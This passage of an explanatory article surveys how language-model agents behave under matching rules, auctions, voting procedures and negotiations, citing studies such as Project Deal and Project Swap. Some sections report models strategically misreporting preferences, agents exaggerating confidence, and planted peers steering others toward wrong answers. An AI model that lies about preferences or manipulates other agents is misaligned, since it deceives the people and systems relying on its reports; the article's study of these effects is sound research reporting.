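The models found lies of this kind. Under the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported often got a better place than they would have if every agent had been honest, sometimes at the expense of others. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single lie, since other agents were lying too, but the pattern suggests deliberate strategy. Under the efficiency-adjusted variant, where profitable lies are harder to identify, misreporting often left the liar worse off.

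### The puzzle of top trading cycles

Top trading cycles performed worse than deferred acceptance, even though honesty is a dominant strategy for applicants under both. Under top trading cycles, Gemini submitted true rankings only about 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which isn't strategy-proof. GPT-5.2 misreported more when the problem was about jobs than when the identical problem was about schools. In some of the job markets, fewer than half of the matchings were efficient.

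Li's property, obvious strategy-proofness, can't explain the difference, because none of the procedures in the study had it in the form the models saw. Each took complete rankings in one go, and an honest agent might get its last choice while an agent that swapped its last two choices might get its favourite. People also don't seem to find top trading cycles especially hard, since 87% to 96% of participants in one earlier experiment ranked honestly under that procedure.

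The experimenters suspect that the procedure was too complicated for the models, or that the models tried too hard to outwit it, but they can't tell from their data which is right. The first explanation looks plausible for GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning switched off and had to answer without working through the cycles. Familiarity with the mechanism may also matter, because the models sometimes named a mechanism or its dominant strategy when the prompt had mentioned neither, probably drawing on text from their training. Adding a sentence that explains why honesty is safe, like the one that nearly eliminated ranking errors under deferred acceptance, would be a simple test of both ideas.

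### Bidding on the next word

All these rules long predate language models, but other researchers have designed mechanisms around how the models work. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), drawing one at random, and repeating. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) uses this process to let several advertisers write one text together. Its example is a joint advertisement for a resort in Hawaii and an airline that flies there. Each advertiser supplies its own model and a single bid, and the auction blends the models' probabilities before drawing each token.

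The simplest blend weights each model by its bid. Suppose there are two possible tokens. Agent 1's model proposes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, agent 2's model proposes 0.3 and 0.7, and the bids are 2 and 1. The probability of the first token is

(2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.63,

which leaves 0.37 for the second. If agent 1 raises its bid to 3, the first token's probability rises to 0.675, closer to the 0.8 that agent 1 wants.

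An advertiser's model doesn't show how much the advertiser would pay for a given shift in probabilities, so Dütting and colleagues assume very little about preferences. An advertiser prefers one blend to another if it brings every token's probability closer to the one its own model proposes, without overshooting it, which leaves many pairs of blends impossible to compare. They require that an advertiser pay more exactly when it gets a blend it prefers, and that its rivals' bids never reverse which of its own bids serves it better. They prove that any auction with both properties is equivalent, after relabelling the bids, to one in which a higher bid never makes the blend worse for the bidder. This plays the same role as Myerson's condition that an agent's chance of winning never falls as its value rises.

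Blending by bids meets the condition. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities also resembles a standard method of training models, but it fails the condition. For example, if one advertiser's model proposes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three tokens and another's proposes 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the logarithmic blend with equal bids gives the first token a probability of 5/9, although both advertisers want 1/2. An advertiser that raises its bid from nearly zero therefore moves that token's probability away from the one it wants.

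The condition also allows a second-price payment. In the example with two tokens, the auction draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs the first token if r is below 0.63. Without agent 1's bid, the cutoff would be 0.3. If r is 0.2 or 0.8, the bid doesn't change the token and agent 1 pays nothing. If r is 0.5, the bid changes the token, and agent 1 pays 2/3, the smallest bid that would have changed it. On average, agent 1 pays about 0.22 per token.

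The weak point is the model that each advertiser submits. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows the true models, and they consider it implausible that an advertiser could gain by distorting its own. For a single token, though, this is easy. If agent 1 submits a model with probabilities 1 and 0 and lowers its bid from 2 to about 0.91, the blend is still 0.63 and 0.37, but the agent's average payment falls from 0.22 to 0.12. The same kind of exaggeration undermines any rule based on averages. Over a whole text, the effect of a distortion is much harder to predict, which may be enough protection for now, though only while advertisers can't work out that effect.

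### Selling half-finished work

Auctions can also decide which agent does the next step of a task. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), each agent buys the work in its current state, improves it, and sells it to the next agent. Only the agent that finishes the task collects the final reward, and earlier agents earn their share by selling the work on.

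One simulation involves translators. Suppose a Korean translation of a French text earns 1 dollar. Translating from English to Korean costs 2 cents, so an English text is worth 98 cents to the agent that does this step. If competition pushes prices close to these values, a Spanish text is worth 97 cents to the agent that can translate it into English for 1 cent, and the French text is worth 96 cents to the agent that can translate it into Spanish for another cent. Translating directly from French to English costs 50 cents, so the agent offering this values the French text at only 48 cents and loses the auction. The agents find the cheapest route without any of them planning it.

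This fails if some step has only one possible buyer. That buyer can offer almost nothing, so the agent before it can't recover its costs and leaves. That may leave only one buyer at the previous step too, and in the simulation the whole market collapsed. A second-price rule could prevent this if the seller received the highest bid while the buyer paid the second-highest, but the platform would have to fund the difference, which was 88 cents in one case. Gemp and colleagues therefore preferred to have winners pay their own bids, which needs no outside money. With two rivals at each step, two of the four bidding methods they tested kept the market going, and with four rivals all of them did.

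They then tried the market on two research tasks. In one, agents with access to separate collections of documents competed to supply evidence for an answer. In the other, HotpotQA, each of ten agents could read only one paragraph. They compared the market with a single controlling model that plans the steps itself.

| Method | News research | Cost per task | HotpotQA | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
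| Small model as controller | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Large model as controller | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |
| Market of small models | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |

On the news task, the market achieved most of the large model's advantage at about a tenth of its cost. On HotpotQA, it only matched a single small model and cost eight times as much, mainly because a separate model had to rate every agent's relevance at each step. A market seems most useful when it is hard to decide which agent to ask.

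In a third test, on difficult mathematics problems, agents bid to write, check or revise a solution, and the process stopped when the highest bid was to submit the answer. This reached 74.8% accuracy with 0.28 revisions per problem. A prompted controller reached 72.6% with 0.24 revisions, and always revising twice reached 71.8%. The auction did better because it directed effort to the problems that needed it.

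In these markets, a small neural network attached to each language model did the bidding, partly because language models are bad at estimating their own chances of success. The network learned to bid from its profits. On the news task, agents that raised their bids a little after losing and lowered them after winning achieved the 73.4%, while agents that used a standard reinforcement-learning method managed only 40%, worse than the single small model. As competition reduced profits, that method counted every thin margin as a failure, so the agents learned to bid less just when they needed to bid more. The operator of an open market would have to accept whatever methods the principals brought, whereas Gemp and colleagues could choose the method for everyone. They also leave malicious bidding and collusion for later work.

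### Rewarding contributions to a shared answer

Agents that share the reward for one answer may rely on each other's effort, much as players may hold back from a common fund. Economists call this situation a *public goods game*. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, had language models contribute in a fixed order, with the last model's output serving as the group's answer. If agent i's contribution scores cᵢ and costs it ℓᵢ, and the final answer scores C, agent i receives

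Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)C + γcᵢC/B,

less a penalty P if C falls below the pass mark B. Here n is the number of agents, and the designer chooses ρ, γ and P. The ρ term shares the group's success equally. The γ term is the addition to the usual game, and it pays an agent for its own contribution in proportion to how well the group does.

Liang and colleagues proved that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, there is only one equilibrium without empty threats, and in it every agent contributes and the task succeeds. Their assumptions directly guarantee part of this result. Because a language model always produces some output, they give every contribution a positive minimum score, which rules out contributing nothing. They also require ρ/n to exceed the cost of any further improvement, which alone makes full effort worthwhile for the last agent, whose score is the group's score.

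They trained three small models with this reward, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The group scored 95% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 92% for the best single model with worked examples in its prompt and 84% for a majority vote among several models. In a separate comparison, three copies of Qwen3 working in a chain scored 77% without the scheme and 94% with it. A single copy scored 89%, so chaining the copies without the scheme had lowered the score, and much of the scheme's gain only recovered that loss.

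The order of the models mattered at least as much. When each model saw only the previous one's output, the orders that ended with the smallest model scored 66% and 71% on the mathematics problems, while all the others scored above 90%. Showing each model every earlier contribution helped with writing code, but often made no difference or did harm on general-knowledge questions.

The reward in these experiments was only a number used in training. If the agents served different principals, somebody would have to fund the bonuses with real money. Whoever scored the contributions would also decide who got paid, so each agent would have a reason to write whatever the scorer would rate highly.

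## Language-model agents that vote

Groups of language-model agents vote either to find a correct answer or to settle conflicting wishes. For example, three agents checking a contract for errors can vote to pool what each has noticed. Agents choosing a maintenance plan for a shared machine may already know exactly what their principals want, and they vote to decide whose wishes prevail. A voting rule that suits one purpose can fail at the other. Social choice theory mostly deals with conflicting wishes, but *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists *epistemic voting*, the search for a correct answer, among the field's established problems.

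### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority about facts. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, his theorem assumes that a question has exactly two possible answers and that everyone votes for one of them. It also assumes that voters are independent of one another, equally likely to be right, and more likely right than wrong. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

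If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

A majority vote among fifteen independent agents, each correct 70% of the time, is correct 95% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when agents are usually wrong, so five agents with an accuracy of 40% choose the right answer only 32% of the time. If five agents with an accuracy of 70% are copies that make identical errors, they always vote the same way and accuracy stays at 70%, as if one agent had voted five times under different identities.

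The margin of a vote also matters. With 70% accuracy, a 3–2 vote for the right answer is 7/3 times as likely as a 3–2 vote for the wrong one. A majority of one is therefore right 70% of the time, no more often than a single agent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the general formula: a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ),

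where p is each voter's accuracy. That makes a 4–1 vote 93% reliable and a unanimous vote of five 99% reliable, but only if the voters really are independent.

### Shared mistakes

Language models are far from independent voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. A majority vote among independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and were wrong on 29 of those.

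Kohli estimates that a panel of n models is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the models' errors. With nine models and φ = 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

One possible cause is that some questions are hard for all the agents. Suppose agents have an accuracy of 80% on four fifths of the questions and 30% on the rest, which averages 70%. Five agents that are otherwise independent then reach 79%, rather than the 84% they would reach if their accuracy were 70% on every question. Adding more agents barely helps. Accuracy never reaches 81%, and it settles at 80% in very large groups because a larger group is more likely to get the hard questions wrong. But Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained only 7% of the shortfall,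 so the models apparently share weaknesses that human disagreement doesn't reveal.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so using more accurate models may not make a majority vote more accurate.

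Mixing model families seems an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured that drop in correlation when they paired models across families. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's acceptance rate to 15% cuts the share to 6.8%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, which came from classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, mixing families lowered the share from 9.8%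 to 8.9% with one type of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often an entire group fails. Three agents might each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, and yet all be wrong together never (if the number of wrong agents is always even) or a quarter of the time (if it is always odd). Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, but no vote among these models could have solved them, because a vote cannot select an answer that nobody gave. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats the best single one unless there is some way to tell which model to trust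 on each question.

However, an operator may not know which model is best. Kohli's panel beat its average member by about 4.5 percentage points, so voting still gives some protection against choosing a poor model.

### Pressure from peers

Agents that read one another's answers before voting vote less independently. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the opinions of five peers, some of whom had been secretly told to argue for a wrong answer, and asked it for a final answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% when all five argued for the wrong answer. Accuracy also fell further when these peers made longer arguments or were more capable. The main tests used models from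 2024 and early 2025, though a reasoning model was similarly susceptible.

Deferring to a majority can be sensible. Suppose an agent and its five peers are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. If four peers disagree with the agent and one agrees, the agent should switch, because by Condorcet's formula the majority's answer is 84% likely to be right. The agents in this experiment went wrong by treating coordinated opponents as if they were independent.

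The same thing can happen without any saboteurs. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds. Of the 1,963 questions on which they disagreed at first, the models ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer for 24%. The share was 12% in mathematics and 35% in law, perhaps because a mistake is easier to demonstrate in a calculation than in a legal argument.

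### Majorities, points and consensus

Agents can also express more than a single choice. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compares several procedures using Llama 3 models. In ranked voting, agents order all the proposed answers, and the answer with the best combined ranking wins. In cumulative voting, each agent divides a fixed number of points among the answers. In consensus procedures, the agents keep discussing until they agree on an answer.

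These procedures can give different results from the same opinions. If two agents each split ten points 6–4 in favour of answer A and a third gives all ten to B, then B wins by 18 points to 12, although two of the three agents prefer A. Whether this improves on majority voting depends on whether confident agents are more often right.

Kaesberg found that consensus worked better on knowledge questions and voting on logic questions. A follow-up, *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), found that voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks and consensus 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. A plausible explanation is that reasoning errors vary from agent to agent, so a vote cancels some of them, whereas an agent that knows a fact can tell the others. In Kaesberg's experiments, results also improved when agents wrote their own solutions before the discussion, and got worse when discussions were longer. Both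 findings fit the jury theorem, which relies on voters judging independently.

A model can also read the answers instead of only counting them. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), an LLM judge ranked eight candidate answers to each question. Taking its first choice gave 69.0% accuracy, about five points more than majority voting on the same answers. Combining its rankings with the vote counts gave nearly 71%. The judge could choose a correct answer when most candidates were wrong, but it sometimes overruled a correct majority.

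### Acting only when support is high enough

Wang and colleagues propose acting on a vote only when the winning answer has enough support. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system averages these across agents. The operator uses questions with known answers to decide how much support an answer needs.

With 99 such questions and a target of 95%, the operator lists the average probability that the agents gave to each correct answer and takes the fifth-lowest as the threshold. For a new question, the system keeps every answer at or above that threshold. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole question. With a threshold of 0.10, the system acts on the top answer if the averages are 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, but sends two candidates to a person if they are 0.80, 0.15 and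 0.05.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability given to its correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five and so falling below the threshold. The guarantee therefore holds even if the agents' stated probabilities are badly calibrated.

In the debates, 586 of 4,158 questions ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The method withheld action on 82% of these, but also on 32% of the questions that ended in correct agreement. The benefit varied widely by subject. In law, questions that the method settled before the last round had an accuracy of 90%, compared with 68% for those settled by unanimous agreement, but the method narrowed only 6% of law questions to a single answer. In mathematics, it narrowed nearly all questions to a single answer, and accuracy was no better than with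 unanimous agreement.

A much simpler rule, which acts only if the top answer averages at least 0.95, caught 79% of the wrong agreements and held up fewer correct ones. The more elaborate method adds a guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer. But the guarantee is only that the answers kept include the correct one 95% of the time, averaged over all questions. If the system acts on 40% of questions and all the failures are among those, one action in eight is wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that stops debating as soon as one answer remains.

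Calibration also assumes that agents behave as they did on the test questions. An agent whose principal profits from a particular answer could exaggerate its confidence, and in a group of three it would control a third of the average. Agents competing for selection exaggerated their confidence in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

### Arrow's theorem and evidence

In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) treats each agent's answer as its preference and concludes from Arrow's impossibility theorem that no optimal decision process exists for combining the answers.

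Arrow's theorem concerns rankings of preferences, and its conditions are meant to make a procedure fair to people who want different things. Agents looking for a correct answer share a goal, so an operator can judge a procedure by how often it is right, and Arrow's conditions may then be undesirable. Suppose three independent agents answer a yes-or-no question with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, while always following the first agent, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense, is right 90%.

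Independence of irrelevant alternatives can be just as unhelpful. If an agent ranks an absurd answer first, it has probably misunderstood the question, which is a good reason to discount its ranking of the other answers.

The best procedure for independent agents choosing between two equally likely answers gives each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the agent's accuracy, and picks the answer with the larger total. An agent with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker agents to outvote the stronger one. In practice, operators may not know these accuracies, and the agents' errors are correlated. Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. This serious problem comes from the agents' shared mistakes, not from Arrow's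 theorem.

### Honest and strategic ballots

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem both apply when agents rank options on behalf of principals who want different things. By the second theorem, an agent will sometimes be able to get a better outcome for its principal by submitting a false ranking. How often language models find such rankings remains to be tested.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for strategic voting. Each test gives a model its true ranking of three to five options, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120 rankings or, under approval voting, 32 sets of approved options. This shows whether a false ballot would have helped and whether the model found the best one.

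In one example, a language model and two other voters rank options A, B and C. The option with the most first places wins, and ties go to the alphabetically first option. The other voters submit the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, while the model's true ranking is C, B, A. If the model votes honestly, each option gets one first place and A, the model's least favourite, wins the tie. The model cannot make C win with any ballot, but it can make B win by ranking B first.

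The full benchmark has 600 elections under five rules: plurality voting as in the example, the Borda count, approval voting, instant-runoff voting, and a rule that counts pairwise victories. The model can gain from a false ballot in exactly half of the elections, so the benchmark can also detect models that misreport for no benefit. Each election comes with four different instructions. One is to submit an honest ballot, one is to get the best achievable winner, one mentions the importance of honesty, and one describes the model as an expert in voting theory.

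Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues released the benchmark without testing any language models on it, and they found no earlier peer-reviewed study that had measured the same behaviour. So there are no results yet on which rules the models exploit, or on how often they vote sincerely when a false ballot would benefit them. The only scores are for simple programs. Where a false ballot could help, a random ballot improved the outcome 22% of the time, from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant-runoff voting. Earlier research with small neural networks found the opposite order, with the Borda count comparatively easy to learn to manipulate and instant-runoff voting hard. The success rate of random ballots is therefore a poor guide to how easily a voter can learn to manipulate a rule.

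Language models will probably find at least some of these ballots, since they found ways to gain by misreporting under the Boston mechanism when they knew everyone's preferences. Results for approval voting will need careful interpretation, because the benchmark counts a ballot as sincere only if it approves the top half of the options, rounded up. With three options, the top half is two, so a model that approves only its favourite would count as misreporting even though that ballot is consistent with its true ranking.

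### Elected leaders

Agents can also elect a leader to set policy for the group. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) simulated groups that harvest a shared resource for up to six rounds. After each harvest, the remaining stock is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, but cannot exceed a fixed maximum. With eight agents, a full stock of 100 units and the average factor of 2, each agent can safely take 6.25 units, because the remaining 50 units double to 100.

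In groups with elections, four agents were candidates, with assigned characters ranging from altruistic to competitive. Each candidate proposed a harvesting policy, the other agents voted, and the candidate with the most votes became leader for that round. All agents then saw the winning policy but chose their harvests privately. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, these groups harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer.

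A comparison with permanent leaders makes the case for elections less clear. The table gives the average total harvest. A "prosocial" leader is one prompted to value the group's reward.

| Setting | No leader | Elected leader | Permanent prosocial leader | Permanent competitive leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents, told to be truthful | 118 | 179 | 221 | 101 |
| GPT-4o, 8 agents, allowed to deceive | 118 | 168 | 197 | 100 |
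| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, told to be truthful | 100 | 161 | 173 | 105 |

If an operator could identify a prosocial agent, appointing it permanently would have worked better, on average, than holding elections. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader also shared the harvest more equally than groups that elected their leaders, partly because competitive candidates kept taking large amounts after they lost. Elections did help by keeping bad leaders out. In groups with one candidate of each character, the prosocial and altruistic candidates received most of the votes, and the competitive one often received none.

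The experiment can't show how much of the gain over leaderless groups came from voting. Groups with elections also had a written policy, a leader's report on the harvest, and altruistic and prosocial candidates who harvested sparingly whether or not they won. Leaderless groups had none of these, and all their agents had neutral prompts. A better comparison would keep the same candidates and policies but choose the leader by lot.

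The voters also all ran on the same model, had similar neutral prompts and shared the goal of making the resource last. Their elections therefore resembled a search for the right policy more than a settlement between principals with conflicting aims.

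## Language-model agents that bargain and trade for people

Unlike the voters who elected a harvest leader, agents that buy and sell for different people don't share a goal, and each also has to find out what its own principal wants. When such an agent gets a poor deal, the cause may be the model it runs on, something it didn't know, or the rules of the market. These causes have different remedies, and several recent experiments help distinguish them by changing one and holding the others fixed.

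### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran among its employees for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each volunteer's answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

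Anthropic also ran three copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and instructions, but no goods changed hands in them. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two copies, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because Anthropic assigned these models at random, differences in people's goods or instructions are unlikely to explain the results.

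In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Using all four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but they may be overstated if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

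Paying for a better agent is partly an arms race, because each person gains mostly at the expense of whoever they trade with. By these estimates, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides of a deal would change the price by only 23 cents, because the effects of upgrading the buyer's and seller's agents nearly cancel. The extra deals could be a net benefit, unless they only replaced deals that other agents would have made.

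People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair and the two ends meant unfair to one side or the other.

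This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, but it is also about what one would expect if 60% of people could tell which result was better. The average fairness rating can also hide a problem, because ratings in opposite directions average out to the middle of the scale. Still, participants saw the results of all four markets side by side. In a real market they would see only one set, so a disadvantage of a few dollars per deal would be even harder to spot.

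Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. With 69 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, and other instructions may matter more. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better results in MIT's international competition for AI negotiators.

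### Stronger and weaker negotiators

Models are hard to compare as negotiators because each one's result depends on its opponent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 got only 37.9% of the gains as a buyer when the seller was a copy of itself. That doesn't make it a weak buyer, since the seller had the same tendencies. The paper also paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with one another in supply-chain negotiations. All 1,440 attempts ended in agreement, and only three deals were irrational, each with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

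A round robin, in which every model meets every other, deals with this problem more thoroughly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports one with 15,000 price negotiations among DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. This is probably the Yale University analysis described in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), since the numbers of negotiations and models match. Every model received the same form of instructions, tools and information about the items, so a consistent difference in results would have to come from the model.

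The simulator was also used to train new negotiators. Models first learned to imitate selected negotiations between language models, then underwent reinforcement learning with rewards computed by fixed rules. If such training becomes common, a principal's bargaining position will depend on access to specialised agents as well as to large general models.

Specialised negotiating programs can outperform language models. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), programs bargained over freight prices for shippers and carriers. Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest specialised programs and won none. The study did not test the leading commercial models, so the result applies mainly to principals who use a small, cheap model.

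Models also differ when they bargain with the same kinds of counterpart. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online shop for a year and negotiate with its suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. Results varied about four times as much between models as between the six types of supplier behaviour.

### Project Swap

An agent can negotiate well and still buy something its principal doesn't need. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this kind of mistake. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well each agent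 understood its person's tastes.

The agents put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as their principals did, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good for such a short conversation, as Anthropic notes, but trading on such estimates is still risky. If two agents swap books because each believes its principal would prefer the other's book, and each belief independently has a 61% chance of being right, both people gain 37% of the time and both lose 15% of the time. In the other 48% of cases, one gains and the other loses.

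Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the readers they represented. When it re-ran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. A stronger model helps one agent get the book it is seeking, while better information about readers makes it more likely that the book is worth having. Longer interviews with readers would therefore probably improve the whole market more than stronger negotiating would.

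### Rankings or exact values

Agents also lack information about each other, and a designer can decide how much of it to reveal. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this on ten models in three games, mostly with copies of the same model on both sides. The experimenters told every agent to maximise its own gain and compared three levels of disclosure:

- *Least*: an agent knows only its own values or costs.
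- *Coarse*: it also gets a limited fact about the others, such as how they rank the goods.
- *Full*: it sees the others' exact values or costs.

In the trading game, two agents exchange units of two resources, and each has plenty of what the other wants. Suppose agent A has two spare units of X and agent B has two spare units of Y. Each agent values its own spare units at 20 each and the other's at 80 each. If they swap all four units, each agent gains 160 − 40 = 120, for a total of 240. If A instead gets both units of Y for one unit of X, A gains 160 − 20 = 140 and B gains 80 − 40 = 40. A does better than in the full swap, but the total falls to 180.

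If A knows only that B prefers X to Y, it can tell that B would accept an equal swap, but not whether B would give up two units for one. If A knows B's exact values, it can calculate that B would still gain 40 from the unequal trade, and A can insist on it. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 behaved this way in one of the markets. They swapped one unit for one when they knew only their own values (50% of the possible gains), two for two when they knew each other's rankings (100%), and one for two when they knew the exact values (75%).

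The averages over 90 markets, as shares of the largest possible total gain, show that exact values can also help:

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly the best trades from rankings, so exact values could mainly help them claim a larger share. In markets where B had more scope to do this, GPT-6 Sol made counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total more than twice as often with exact values as with rankings. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, and A's fell by 22.5. Sonnet 5 had been missing good trades, and exact values improved its proposals enough that both sides gained more, even though it also made such counteroffers.

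Exact values also become more useful as good trades get harder to find. With ten resources instead of two, full disclosure gave better results than coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

The instructions probably encouraged the agents to extract gains from each other, because they told an agent with exact values to calculate what the other would gain from each serious offer and said that equal gains were not an objective. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that their agents worked out the other side's preferences accurately and early, but didn't reliably get better deals as a result. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers instead. Opening offers may also have mattered in Project Deal, where Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold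 it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35.

### More agreement, less equal shares

In the second game, a seller and a buyer bargain over the price of one item. Erdogan and colleagues scored each result by a version of the product that Nash's solution maximises. With cost c, value v and price p, the score is

4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)².

An equal split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. If the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer, a price of 60 scores 1, a price of 70 scores 0.75 and a price of 78 scores about 0.19.

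Under coarse disclosure, the agents knew only whether some price would benefit both of them. Revealing the exact numbers often led to more deals but less equal ones. With four messages allowed, it raised the agreement rate between copies of GPT-5.1 from 70% to 93% but lowered the average score of their agreements from 0.84 to 0.24.

The protocol helps explain this. The last message could only accept or reject, and the number of messages was always even, so the agent that spoke first also made the last offer. Waiting did not reduce either agent's gains before the deadline. If both agents know the exact numbers and care only about their own gains, the theory of alternating offers predicts that the first speaker takes almost everything.

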